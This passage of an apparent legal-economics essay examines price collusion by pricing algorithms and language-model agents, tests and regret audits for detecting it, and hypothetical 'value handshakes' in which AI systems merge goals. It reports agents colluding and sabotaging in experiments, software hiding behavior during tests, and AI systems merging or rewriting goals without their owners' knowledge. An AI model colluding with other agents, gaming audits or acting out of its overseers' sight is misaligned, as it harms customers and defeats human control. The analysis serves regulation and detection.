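Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient DeepSeek agents from two to five. They report that prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five, and conclude that more sellers break up coordination. These figures understate the problem, because they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers. That price falls as more sellers enter. Solving the paper's demand equation for each number of sellers gives a different picture:

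| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the exact price that a monopolist would charge, perhaps partly because it is a round number. Four sellers charged about as much above the competitive level as two did. With five sellers, the price never became stable. The table gives the average of the lowest prices in the final period for that case, and even that average was well above the competitive level.

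Extra sellers slowed coordination. Four agents took 542 periods to meet the stability test, compared with 195 for two. All the agents had a δ of 0.95, above the 0.8 that five identical sellers need in the textbook calculation, so impatience probably didn't stop them from coordinating. They may have found it harder to settle on one price. The experiments support the usual view that a market of five is safer than a market of three, but they are much less reassuring about a market of four than the published percentages suggest.

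### How the owner sets up the agent

High prices should be hardest to sustain in the booksellers' market, where the products are identical. Bichler and colleagues found that language models can sustain them even there, depending on how their owners connect them to the market. Pairs of agents kept prices high when each model received the full list of recent prices, including its rival's, and set one new price every period, an arrangement that follows Fish's design. Pairs moved toward the competitive price when each model received only a summary of its own results and chose a set of probabilities every 25 periods, which ordinary software then used to draw each price at random.

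The second arrangement is also cheaper, because the owner pays for far fewer calls to the model. A bookseller with thousands of low-priced titles might choose it to save money and so compete without intending to. When the researchers matched an agent that set a single price with one that used probabilities, the first sometimes held a high price while the second sold just below it. Occasionally the first agent briefly cut its price to win back some customers. Prices kept changing, but both sellers charged more than their costs.

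An authority that tests an agent would therefore need to know what data the agent sees, how often it acts and what it remembers, in addition to the name of the model and the text of the prompt.

### Experiments in which agents can send messages

In all the pricing experiments above, the agents could communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues even made sure that OpenAI would not use one agent's queries to train the model behind the other, since that might have passed information between the agents.

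*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) reports that sellers in simulated markets were more likely to coordinate their prices when they could message one another. The result is useful for a firm that gives its agent an email account, but it doesn't apply to the booksellers, because agents that write to each other about prices supply the communication that courts already look for in cartel cases.

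Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, coordination failures and sabotage in experiments with groups of the company's own Claude agents. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese summary of the work, describes agents colluding on prices through public signals even when they had no direct contact. Whether this would be legal depends on what the signals were. If they were ordinary prices, the agents did what American law permits two petrol station owners to do. If they were announcements of no use to customers, the case would look more like the airlines' ticket dates.

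### What is known about real markets

Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. The faster markup growth could reflect coordination or, equally, better estimates of what customers will pay.

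No field study of language-model agents yet compares with the one on German petrol. Keppo and colleagues explain that firms have adopted these agents too recently to produce enough public data. The simulations leave out many conditions that real sellers face, such as stock shortages, new competitors and managers who override the software. Fish and colleagues did add random noise and differences in demand between the two firms, and prices stayed high. But each agent faced only one rival selling one product, while a popular book on Amazon may have dozens of sellers. The experiments are more relevant to markets with two to four sellers, public prices and frequent price changes, such as petrol stations in a small town or airlines on a single route.

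The evidence is now strong enough to make independent coordination a realistic explanation for high prices in such markets. This evidence helps defendants as well as their critics, because it strengthens the defense that *Wood Pulp* leaves open to the booksellers. Even a firm whose managers did fix prices with a competitor could now cite these experiments to argue that its software reached the same price by itself.

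## Whether testing can tell coordination from competition

If cartel law no longer requires proof of an agreement, it needs another way to identify wrongdoing. Harrington's ban, Sethi's retraining orders and a CMA remedy would all require someone to examine a pricing agent and decide whether it coordinates with its rivals or competes with them. An examiner can read the agent's code, run the agent on invented data, or study its record in the real market.

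### Reading the code

An examiner can read the pricing rules of repricing tools like GB eye's and of simple learning agents. For a Q-learning agent, the examiner can recover the whole rule by finding the price with the highest stored estimate for each possible outcome of the previous period. That means checking four outcomes in the two-price game and 225 in Calvano's 2020 market, which is easy for a computer.

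Deep neural networks are too opaque for this method, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) adds that expert review is expensive and may expose trade secrets. A regulator could shift the work to firms by publishing a formal definition of prohibited behavior and requiring a machine-checkable proof that an agent never engages in it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) lists this as a possible rule. Courts would find such a proof easy to use, but someone would first have to write the definition, and proving something about a neural network is much harder than proving it about a table of 225 prices.

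### Feeding an agent invented price histories

In dynamic testing, the examiner runs the agent on chosen inputs and records its prices. Harrington describes two rules for the two-price game that show how this could work. One agent always charges the low price. The other charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price if they charged different ones. Two agents that follow the second rule and start high will stay high, and they punish any undercutting with one period of low prices. The examiner enters each possible history and notes what the agent charges next:

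| Agent's last price | Rival's last price | Punishing agent charges | Other agent charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Low |
| High | Low | Low | Low |
| Low | High | Low | Low |
| Low | Low | High | Low |

Only the rival's price differs between the first two rows, so the punishing agent's drop from high to low must be a response to the rival's cut. The last row is also informative, because an agent that raises its price after both charged the low one will earn 1 instead of 2 unless its rival does the same. The examiner can run this test on a language model as easily as on a table of numbers.

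Testing is harder in real markets, because a competing firm will often cut its price when a rival does, to keep its customers. The examiner must therefore ask whether the agent cut its price further than was profitable that day. That requires an estimate of demand, and in a lawsuit each side's expert would probably offer a different one.

Another difficulty is that an agent has too many possible inputs to test them all. Harrington suggests varying only the rivals' prices, across a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. Hartline, Long and Zhang are less hopeful, because an agent may meet market conditions that no examiner thought of. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A firm could also hide the behavior during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. Failing a test is therefore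 much stronger evidence of coordination than passing one is of competition.

### What regret measures

A test for punishment is also reliable only if high prices depend on threats, and sometimes they don't. The counterexample involves a large family of learning algorithms that computer scientists define by their "regret".

Regret is the extra profit a seller could have earned by charging the best single price throughout, given what rivals and customers actually did. Swap regret is the extra profit she could have earned by replacing each price she used with another, for example by charging $10 every time she actually charged $12.

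Suppose a bookseller charged $8 on 50 days and $12 on another 50. The table shows her daily profit, with the amounts she actually earned in bold.

| | At $8 | At $10 | At $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Days she charged $8** | **$100** | $60 | $20 |
| **Days she charged $12** | $90 | $150 | **$120** |

She earned $11,000 in all. The best single price, $10, would have earned $10,500, so she has no regret in the ordinary sense. But if she had charged $10 on each of the $12 days, she would have earned $12,500. Her swap regret is $1,500, or $15 a day. In symbols, average swap regret over T periods is

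max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where pₜ is the price she charged in period t, uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that period, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another or leaves it alone.

A no-regret algorithm has average regret that shrinks toward zero over time, whatever its rival does. A no-swap-regret algorithm meets a stricter standard. Both seem harmless because they are designed only to earn as much as possible in the conditions they face. If every seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, prices end up at the competitive level.

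### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where only one of two sellers uses such an algorithm. The other picks its prices at random with fixed probabilities, so it never reacts to anything and cannot make threats.

A small example shows why prices rise. Two sellers offer the same book at a whole-dollar price from $1 to $10. The book costs them nothing, the cheaper seller gets the customer, and they split the business if their prices are equal. If both competed, the price would be no more than $2. Instead, seller B tosses a coin each day and charges $10 for heads and $5 for tails. Seller A's no-regret algorithm settles on $9, which wins the customer whenever B charges $10 and earns A an average of $4.50 per customer. No other price earns more. A price of $4, for example, would always undercut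 B but earn only $4. Customers pay $9 on half the days and $5 on the rest, an average of $7, and B earns an average of $2.50.

Both sellers earn more than twice what they would under competition, although B ignores A and A only makes its best reply to B. The coin isn't essential. If B instead chose each of the ten prices equally often, A would settle on $5 and customers would pay $4 on average.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the general result for any no-regret algorithm, as long as the other seller earns at least what random pricing would bring. Their proof guarantees the random seller only a small profit, about 1 percent of the monopoly price, but in their calculations the best fixed set of probabilities produced an average price of more than two-thirds of the monopoly price. They also show that when one seller uses that strategy against a no-swap-regret algorithm, neither seller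 can gain significantly by switching to any other algorithm, so the high price can last without either seller making a mistake.

Their market has only two sellers, and customers buy the same total quantity at any price up to the maximum, which favors high prices. Few firms set prices by tossing coins, though a shop with a high list price and unpredictable half-price days does something similar.

A dynamic test would clear both sellers. B's price never depends on A's, and A responds to B only as a competitor would. They are not colluding under Harrington's definition, which requires rewards and punishments, so his ban would not cover them even if it worked perfectly. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to change. A legislature could also leave such cases alone, since B has only chosen its own prices.

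### Auditing sellers for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose testing a seller's results instead of looking for threats. The seller's software keeps a record while it operates, and an auditor uses the record to estimate the seller's swap regret and passes the seller if that regret is low.

In the two-price game, a firm that always prices high against a rival that also prices high earns 4 per period, when it could have earned 6 by pricing low. Its regret is therefore 2, and it fails the test. A firm that prices low against a low-pricing rival has no regret and passes. The auditor does not need to read any code or know what the rivals charged.

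Ordinary regret would be too weak a standard. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and customers value each product at anything between 0 and 1. Competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 can recognize customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per customer, slightly more than any single price would bring, so it has no ordinary regret. But if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, it would have earned about 0.191. Only a test for swap regret would show that it was holding back from competing for the customers with higher valuations.

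The record must contain the price charged in each period, the quantity sold, and the probability with which the software chose each possible price. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate what other prices would have earned. If the software charges $10 one time in twenty and sells three books when it does, the auditor counts those three sales as sixty to make up for the periods in which the software charged something else. A language model that only names a price does not supply these probabilities. Hartline, Wang and Zhang show that an auditor can estimate them from the prices charged if the agent changes its behavior slowly.

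The 2024 version also requires the software to occasionally try every possible price, even if the owner prefers $2.99 to $3.00. The 2025 version drops this requirement and instead makes worst-case assumptions about prices the seller never tried.

The audit offers a guarantee in both directions. With enough data, a seller whose regret is below a chosen threshold r will pass with high probability, and one whose regret is at least 2r will fail with high probability. The number of pricing decisions that is enough for this is

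T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, P the highest price, α the accepted chance of error and π the lowest probability the software gives any price. Suppose there are ten prices, each has at least a 1 percent chance, r is 5 percent of the highest price, and α is 5 percent. The formula then gives about 6.8 billion decisions, which would take more than 200 years at one per second. The formula is cautious, but the audit adds a margin of error that depends on the same quantities. If π stayed at 1 percent, a seller with less than a quarter of that number would fail even with an estimated regret of zero. Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept that their method suits online markets with very frequent transactions. For most booksellers it is not yet practical.

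### Sellers the audit would misjudge

The audit wrongly fails sellers who are bad at maximizing profit. Hartline, Wang and Zhang don't consider this a serious problem, because good software is easy to find and a firm has little reason to use anything else. But a charity bookshop might deliberately charge less than the most profitable price. A new shop might do the same to attract customers who will return, and the audit counts only the profit from each period. The audit also assumes constant costs, so it may fail a seller whose costs change. It may also fail an agent that calculates badly, as some in Keppo's experiments perhaps did.

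The coin-tossing seller would also fail the audit. With A charging $9, B could have earned $8 a day by charging $8, so its regret is $5.50 a day. But B could not have earned that for long, because A would have learned to charge $7. The audit holds the rival's prices fixed, so a seller can fail for passing up a profit it could not have kept earning.

Computer scientists disagree about whether B deserves to fail. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Hartline said he would ban all pricing algorithms except no-swap-regret ones. In his view, a seller must always have a way to avoid colluding, whatever its rivals do, and a no-swap-regret algorithm provides one. Aaron Roth, who worked on the coin-tosser's problem with Arunachaleswaran, objected that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", and that this has not been illegal. Roth's objection is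 persuasive if failing the audit leads to a fine, but less so if the seller only has to change its software.

The audit can also pass sellers it should fail, because the auditor may not know a seller's costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two Q-learning agents with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The agents mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65 instead of the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, that seller would pass as an honest seller with higher costs. An auditor can prevent this by investigating what costs are reasonable in that market, but the audit then loses some of the simplicity of a per se rule.

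### Whether firms agreed to buy the same software

Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, considers a different situation, in which competitors buy pricing software from the same vendor, and proposes a test for whether they decided to do so together. He argues that if they did, the vendor will design the software as a cartel manager would, and its users' prices will rise as more firms adopt it. If each firm decided alone, users' average price will not depend on how many firms use the software.

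For example, suppose many firms have no production costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + P units, where p is its own price and P is the average price of its rivals. Suppose also that if firms have an agreement, the vendor sets the price that maximizes its users' combined profit, while each remaining firm sets the price that maximizes its own profit.

| Share of firms using the software | Users' price with an agreement | Other firms' price with an agreement | Average price without an agreement |
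|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.29 | 4.02 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 4.68 | 4.10 | 4.00 |
| 75% | 5.22 | 4.24 | 4.00 |
| 100% | 6.00 | – | 4.00 |

The example suggests that, without an agreement, a vendor may not profit from offering software that weakens competition and raises prices. When half the firms use the cartel's software, each user earns about 32.9 and each of the other firms about 33.6. A firm that decides alone would therefore rather stay out and benefit from the others' high prices.

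Harrington offers this pattern as a plus factor under existing law. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, a summary of the research, adds that authorities could use the pattern to choose markets to investigate. The summary also reports that the study of German petrol stations found prices rising with adoption. Harrington discloses that a defendant in litigation over hotels' use of a data analytics company retained him after he began his study.

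The test does not help with the two booksellers, who may have different vendors and made no joint decision. It could even mislead a court if the vendor's software learns after the firms install it, because agents that had learned to coordinate would also charge more as more rivals used them, without any agreement among their owners. The German pattern therefore does not settle whether the stations had an agreement. Harrington, in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, also allows that a vendor may recommend supracompetitive prices without its clients' knowledge. In that case, proof that the software raised prices would not prove that its users had agreed to the increase.

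### A rule firms can follow and courts can apply

The methods differ in whether a firm can use them to check itself before it breaks the law, and in how much a court could rely on the result.

| Method | Can the firm check in advance? | Can a court rely on it? | Covers the booksellers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading code** | Yes, if the rule is simple | Yes, if the rule is simple | Only if their agents are simple |
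| **Dynamic testing** | Partly, because agents keep learning | More on a failure than on a pass | Yes |
| **Regret audit** | It can choose suitable software, but must trade before an audit | Yes, with ample data and known costs | In principle |
| **Harrington's agreement test** | It already knows whether it agreed | As supporting evidence | No |

The regret audit comes closest to answering Breyer's objection that a court can't order a firm to ignore its rivals' likely reactions. Swap regret compares prices as if rivals would not react. A firm can comply by buying an algorithm that keeps its swap regret low, without knowing what software its rivals use. But the audit covers only what happened. In an example from Hartline, Wang and Zhang, a seller tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes, even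 if the auditor knows about the coin.

Dynamic testing is more useful before launch and after a court orders a firm to retrain its agent, because the examiner can then look for one known form of punishment. It is a weaker basis for damages because agents keep learning.

A legislature could reduce the harm from wrong results by treating a passed audit as a defense instead of requiring every firm to pass one. Firms with frequent sales could choose low-regret software and keep the records to prove it. The charity bookshop and the coin-tossing seller would lack that defense, but an authority could penalize them only after showing that their software punished price cuts. The drawback is that customers would keep paying $7 for the coin-tossing seller's book.

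## How the law would classify a value handshake between AI systems

All the tests for coordination examine how an agent behaves toward its rivals. After a value handshake there might be no rival left, because the two systems would have merged or begun to pursue the same mix of goals. The value handshake is still a thought experiment, drawn from online discussions of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

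In the usual story, one AI exists to make paperclips and another to make thumbtacks, and both could use the same territory. If they fight, each may be destroyed, and even the winner will have spent resources on weapons and may be too weak to resist a third party. If both can predict the outcome, fighting is also pointless. They could instead divide the territory by treaty, or replace themselves with a single system that pursues both goals, weighted by each side's bargaining strength, such as its chance of winning the war.

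### Two sites, two products

Suppose the paperclip system would win with a probability of 60 percent, and that there are two sites to divide. Each site can make either product:

| | Used for paperclips | Used for thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Site X** | 10 | 2 |
| **Site Y** | 2 | 10 |

The winner of a war would take both sites and make 12 units of its own product. Before counting any damage, the paperclip system's expected output is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 clips and the thumbtack system's is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 tacks. Splitting each site 60–40 gives them the same amounts without a war.

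A merged system values a clip at 0.6 and a tack at 0.4. At site X, clips score 6 and tacks 0.8, so it makes clips. At site Y, clips score 1.2 and tacks 4, so it makes tacks. It produces 10 clips and 10 tacks, which is better for both goals than fighting or splitting.

The two systems could get the same result as a merger by swapping their shares, if each could trust the other to keep the deal. Suppose one side would win a war 90 percent of the time, and the two agree to draw lots at those odds instead of fighting. If nothing binds the stronger side, it can attack after losing the draw, which raises its overall chance of winning to 99 percent. A merger removes this danger because neither original system remains to break the deal.

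Choosing the weights takes more care than the story suggests. At 90–10, a merged system that simply added up the weighted goals would use both sites for clips and make no tacks. The thumbtack system could expect 1.2 tacks from a split, so it would refuse to merge. Both would gain if the merged system divided site Y equally, making 11 clips and 5 tacks, but the deal would have to specify that division. Many AI systems also have no explicit list of goals to weigh, so they would have to negotiate how a jointly built successor should behave. Each would need to check that the other had not kept a hidden copy of itself.

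### How this differs from coordinating on price

Separate firms have to keep coordinating prices period after period, usually under the threat of a price war, whereas a completed handshake happens once and needs no such threat.

Harrington's two-price game shows the difference. Suppose the two booksellers' agents merged into one that gave equal weight to each firm's profit. The merged agent would score 4 if both firms priced high, 3.5 if one undercut the other, and 2 if both priced low, so it would price high for both, even in a market that lasted only one day. The discount factor δ, which determines whether separate firms can sustain the high price, would no longer matter.

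Unequal weights could change the result. If firm A's profit had a weight of 0.7, the merged agent would do better by pricing low for A and high for B, which scores 4.5. B would then earn 1, less than the 2 it earned by competing, so its owner would have good reason to reject the bargain.

The booksellers' handshake makes customers pay higher prices, as a cartel does. The paperclip and thumbtack systems have no customers, so their bargain does not work by overcharging anyone, though it may harm other people.

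### Negotiated handshakes

No court has ruled on a value handshake, so this section applies existing doctrine to a hypothetical case. It assumes that each system belongs to a different firm and that the firm is legally responsible for what its system does. If a system had no owner, there might be nobody to sue.

A negotiated handshake would leave far better evidence of an agreement than tacit pricing does. The systems would exchange offers about how much weight each system's goals should get, accept one, and specify the goals of their successor. A program that two rivals wrote together to pursue their combined goals fits the courts' phrase "unity of purpose" unusually well. A court that accepts emails between two pricing agents as evidence of an agreement would have little reason to reject these messages, even if a defendant argued that software cannot have a meeting of minds.

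Systems that can read or predict each other may not need to negotiate. In *Algorithms as Illegal Agreements*, Gal (2019) writes that algorithms can "read the minds" of other algorithms before those algorithms act. She thinks lawyers must therefore reconsider what they mean by intent, consent, communication and a meeting of minds, and she rejects the claim that current law is sufficient.

### Programs that read each other

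*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how reading code can replace a promise. A program is a set of instructions, but also a file that another program can read. Suppose each bookseller submits a program to a shared computer, which runs both programs once. Each program contains the same rule: price high if the other program's text is identical to its own, and price low otherwise.

The texts match, so both firms price high and earn 4. If one owner submits a different program, the texts differ, the other firm's program prices low, and the owner who deviated earns at most 2. Neither owner can gain by changing her program, so the two programs are in equilibrium. The firms cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, which ordinary strategies cannot achieve.

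Tennenholtz extends the result to any number of players and a wide range of outcomes. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs choose the actions that keep that player's payoff lowest. In Harrington's game, a firm can always secure 2 by pricing low. Programs can therefore sustain any outcome the firms can reach by choosing their own prices, at random if necessary, as long as each earns at least 2. For example, B could always price high while A priced low half the time, giving A an average of 5 and B an average of 2.5. The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes the players will choose, just as the handshake story leaves the exact weights to bargaining.

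Gal cites the economist George Stigler's three conditions for coordination: an understanding on terms, a way to detect cheating, and a credible threat of retaliation. Tennenholtz's program meets the last two by itself. It detects a deviation before anyone has acted on it, and its instruction to price low is the retaliation. The firms still have to reach an understanding on terms, which is the part that concerns cartel law.

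Two competitors are unlikely to submit identical text by chance, so a plaintiff could cite the match as evidence that they had been in contact or had a common supplier. More flexible programs would leave less evidence. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the rival's program to see what it does. Such programs treat rivals that act alike the same way, even if their code differs, so competitors would not need to share a text.

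The classification would probably depend most on how each system got the other's code. A firm that gives a rival its agent's code discloses its future prices and the conditions under which it will keep them high. In Europe, that looks like the contact that turns parallel conduct into a concerted practice. An American court could treat two such disclosures as an exchange of assurances. A system that predicts its rival from public behavior has received nothing from the rival, so its owner could use the same defense as a petrol station owner who has learned that the station opposite will follow price changes.

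### Pricing software that rivals can decode

*Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) applies a similar idea to ordinary markets. In the model, firms commit to pricing algorithms for a while, can discover how their competitors' algorithms work, and occasionally get a chance to replace their own.

Salcedo explains the mechanism with a two-day example. Each day, two firms each earn 2 if both price high and 1 if both price low. If only one prices low, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Firm 1's software prices low on the first day and copies firm 2's first-day price on the second. Firm 2 has decoded this rule. Firm 1 replaces its software overnight with probability μ.

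If firm 2 prices low on the first day, it earns 1. On the second day it earns 1 if the software is unchanged and at most 3 if firm 1 has replaced it. Its total is therefore at most

1 + (1 − μ) × 1 + μ × 3 = 2 + 2μ.

If firm 2 instead prices high on the first day and low on the second, it earns nothing at first. It then earns 3 if the software is unchanged and at least 1 if it is not, for a total of at least

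0 + (1 − μ) × 3 + μ × 1 = 3 − 2μ.

The second plan is better whenever μ is below 1/4. Firm 2 raises its price because it knows that firm 1's software will follow. In Harrington's game, by contrast, a firm that raises its price first risks being the only one charging the high price. Salcedo shows more generally that if customers arrive often and firms seldom replace their software, the firms' combined profits are close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium.

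"Seldom" has to mean very seldom. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, point out that the result holds in the limit where firms almost never change their algorithms. They measure how much a firm cares about the period after the next change by

β = μ/(μ + r),

where μ is now the number of changes per year and r is the interest rate. Salcedo's result needs β close to zero. At 5 percent interest, even a β of 0.5 means that a firm changes its algorithm about once in 20 years, and a β of 0.1 means once in 180 years. A firm that changes it five times a year has a β of about 0.99.

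In Lamba and Zhuk's model in *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), some collusion is inevitable even though sellers can change their algorithms often. This result assumes that each seller chooses an algorithm by looking only at the rival's current one. If sellers can also consider all the algorithms they used before, many outcomes are possible, including competition, although Lamba and Zhuk think the strategies needed for some of them are unrealistically complicated.

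A seller can decode simple pricing software without seeing its code. In Lamba and Zhuk's model, an algorithm responds only to the rival's price, so a seller can learn the whole rule by trying each price and watching the response. The number of trials rises no faster than the number of possible prices. American law treats this as watching a competitor. A language model would be much harder to decode this way, because its response may depend on months of price history and on its own notes.

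Salcedo's model suggests that firms can coordinate without assurances if they understand each other's software and can count on it to stay the same for a while. Its firms do not make a value handshake, because they remain separate and keep their own profits. But two advanced systems might likewise predict that a 60–40 mix of their goals was the best bargain available, and each might then rewrite its goals to match. A plaintiff would find two systems with the same new goals and no message between them.

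Sethi might still call this a tacit agreement, but his theory covers only means of coordination with no significant benefit. A handshake that produces 20 units instead of 12 has an obvious benefit, so it fits the theory less well than a program that exists only to punish price cuts.

### Whether merging goals restrains trade

An agreement violates Section 1 only if it unreasonably restrains trade. The booksellers' handshake would do so by ending price competition between them, and a court would probably treat it as price fixing, which is illegal per se. The systems wrote about goals and weights without mentioning prices, but that would make little difference if the bargain was meant to affect prices.

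The paperclip and thumbtack systems are a harder case. If they take what they need without buying or selling anything, there is no trade to restrain. Two research systems that merged their goals to choose experiments might also fall outside cartel law, unless their owners competed to sell the results. The law protects competition in markets, and a handshake could endanger the public without affecting any market.

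Suppose instead that the sites are for sale at auction, and that each clip or tack sells for $1. Site X is worth $10 to the paperclip system and $2 to the thumbtack system, so the paperclip system wins it for slightly more than $2. The thumbtack system wins site Y for about the same price. After a merger there is only one bidder, and it can offer the owners much less. The two systems compete as buyers, even though clips and tacks do not compete for the same customers. Cartel law also covers buyers who agree not to bid against each other.

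The auction also weakens the handshake's best defense. Separate bidding already puts each site to its best use and produces 10 clips and 10 tacks, so the merger adds no output and only lowers the price the sites' owners receive. The original example showed a large gain because it compared the merger with a war or a crude split. Competing firms in a working market usually have better alternatives.

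### When two decision-makers become one

Defendants might argue that a merged system cannot conspire with itself. The main authority for this is the Supreme Court's *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984). Copperweld had bought a steel tubing business, Regal, and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. The two companies tried to keep a new competitor, Independence Tube, out of the market, partly by sending its equipment supplier a warning letter. A jury found that parent and subsidiary had conspired and awarded about $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled.

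The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1. They have "a complete unity of interest", so an agreement between them does not combine economic power that previously served different interests. The Court admitted that this leaves a "gap", because one large firm can restrain trade as much as two conspirators can, but it thought other laws would cover most of it. Three justices dissented and would have judged such agreements by their effect on competition.

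Under *Copperweld*, a handshake between two AI systems owned by the same company would not be an agreement in the legal sense. A retailer could merge the goals of its purchasing agent and its pricing agent, just as two of its managers can settle on a common plan.

The rule helps competitors' systems much less. Their handshake is the sudden joining of separate interests that the Court found missing in *Copperweld*. The Court also repeated its warning, from an earlier case about taxi companies that had come under common control, that an affiliation "flowing from an illegal conspiracy" does not protect the conspirators. Even if the merged system counts as one decision-maker afterward, a court can examine the bargain that created it.

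AI systems that complete a value handshake may still not count as one decision-maker. In *American Needle* (2010), the National Football League's teams argued that they acted as a single entity when they licensed their intellectual property together. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NFL, Member Teams Not a “Single Entity” Immune to Prosecution*, the Supreme Court required courts to treat this licensing as cooperation among separate entities. A client advisory by the law firm Kelley Drye explains that the Court asked whether the teams were "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests". They were, because they compete for fans and apparel sales as well as on the field. Arnold & Porter (2010) adds that the Court looked at substance instead of form.

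Two booksellers run by one merged agent are more like the football teams than like Copperweld and Regal. The agent makes one set of decisions, but the firms have different shareholders, and each would still prefer a larger share of the profit. A court could treat the agent as a hub and the firms as its spokes. The Third Circuit described the plaintiffs' account of the Rainmaker software in similar terms, as "a single decision-maker or hub". Having one decision-maker protects businesses from a conspiracy claim when a single company owns them all, but it may be the best evidence against them when competitors own them.

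A plaintiff would still have to prove a rim, meaning an agreement between the two firms. If both managers knew that one agent now served both firms and kept using it, the inference of agreement would be strong, because each would have handed her pricing to an agent that also worked for her rival. If the agents had merged without telling anyone, the managers would not have agreed to anything. The plaintiff would then have to rely on the agents' own bargain and argue that the firms are responsible for it.

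The government proposed a test in *American Needle* that might have helped the booksellers. Pillsbury reports that the test would have treated firms as unable to conspire once they had "effectively merged" the relevant part of their operations, provided the restraint did not significantly affect competition outside that part. The Court found it unnecessary to adopt the test. The booksellers could say that they had merged their pricing completely, but they would still compete on delivery, service and choice of titles, and a shared pricing agent would weaken that competition by giving each less reason to win the other's customers.

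### Treating the handshake as a merger

Merger control avoids some of these problems because an authority does not have to prove a secret agreement or find a message. In *Copperweld*, the Supreme Court noted that a company's first acquisition of control over another is always open to review under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger statute.

Section 7, however, applies only to acquisitions of stock or assets, and the EU's merger regulation applies only to lasting changes in the control of a business. A goal is neither an asset nor a business, but the code, trained models, data and computers behind it are assets. Whether either law applies therefore depends on how the systems carry out the handshake.

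| What the systems do | Agreement under Section 1 | Merger control |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate, then pool their code and data in one successor | Likely, with a record of the bargain | Probably applies, because assets change hands |
| Negotiate, then each rewrites its own goals | Likely, with a record of the bargain | Doubtful, because each firm keeps its own assets |
| Predict each other, then each rewrites its own goals | Doubtful, because there is no communication | Doubtful, because each firm keeps its own assets |
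| Merge inside one company | None, under *Copperweld* | Does not apply, because control does not change |

Merger control fits the first case best. Two firms that put their systems into a jointly run successor have nearly formed a joint venture, and if the successor makes most of their commercial decisions, they have nearly merged. An authority could compare prices and output with and without the successor, as it would in any merger. It would also have to decide who controls the successor. Because software is not a legal person that can own a business, the authority would probably find that the two firms control it jointly, even if neither can direct it in practice.

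Merger control procedure fits less well. Authorities usually learn about a merger because the firms report it in advance, which firms do only for transactions above certain sizes. The process depends on people knowing about a deal and planning it for months. Two AI systems could exchange files in minutes, perhaps without their owners' knowledge, and the transaction might have no price to measure its size by.

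Neither cartel law nor merger control is likely to cover AI systems that predict each other and then separately adopt the same goals. If such systems set prices, the result could be as bad for customers as a merger to monopoly. *Copperweld* lists Section 2 of the Sherman Act and Section 5 of the FTC Act as the remaining controls on a single enterprise. But Section 2 requires at least a threat of monopoly, and courts have seldom accepted Section 5 cases without an agreement or a bad purpose. A British market investigation would fit better because it requires neither an agreement nor an acquisition.

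## Whether legal control could stop AI systems from merging their goals

Existing law would probably not cover a value handshake in which two systems predict each other and then separately rewrite their own goals. A legislature could pass a new law to cover it, but drafting that law would be difficult, and getting AI systems to obey it would be much harder.

A statute could require a firm to get an authority's approval before letting its AI system adopt a competitor's goals or hand its work to a jointly built successor. Like Harrington's ban on collusive pricing software, it would not require proof of an agreement. Requiring approval makes more sense than a flat ban because some mergers of goals are useful. The paperclip and thumbtack systems together made 20 units after merging, but would have made 12 if they had split each site.

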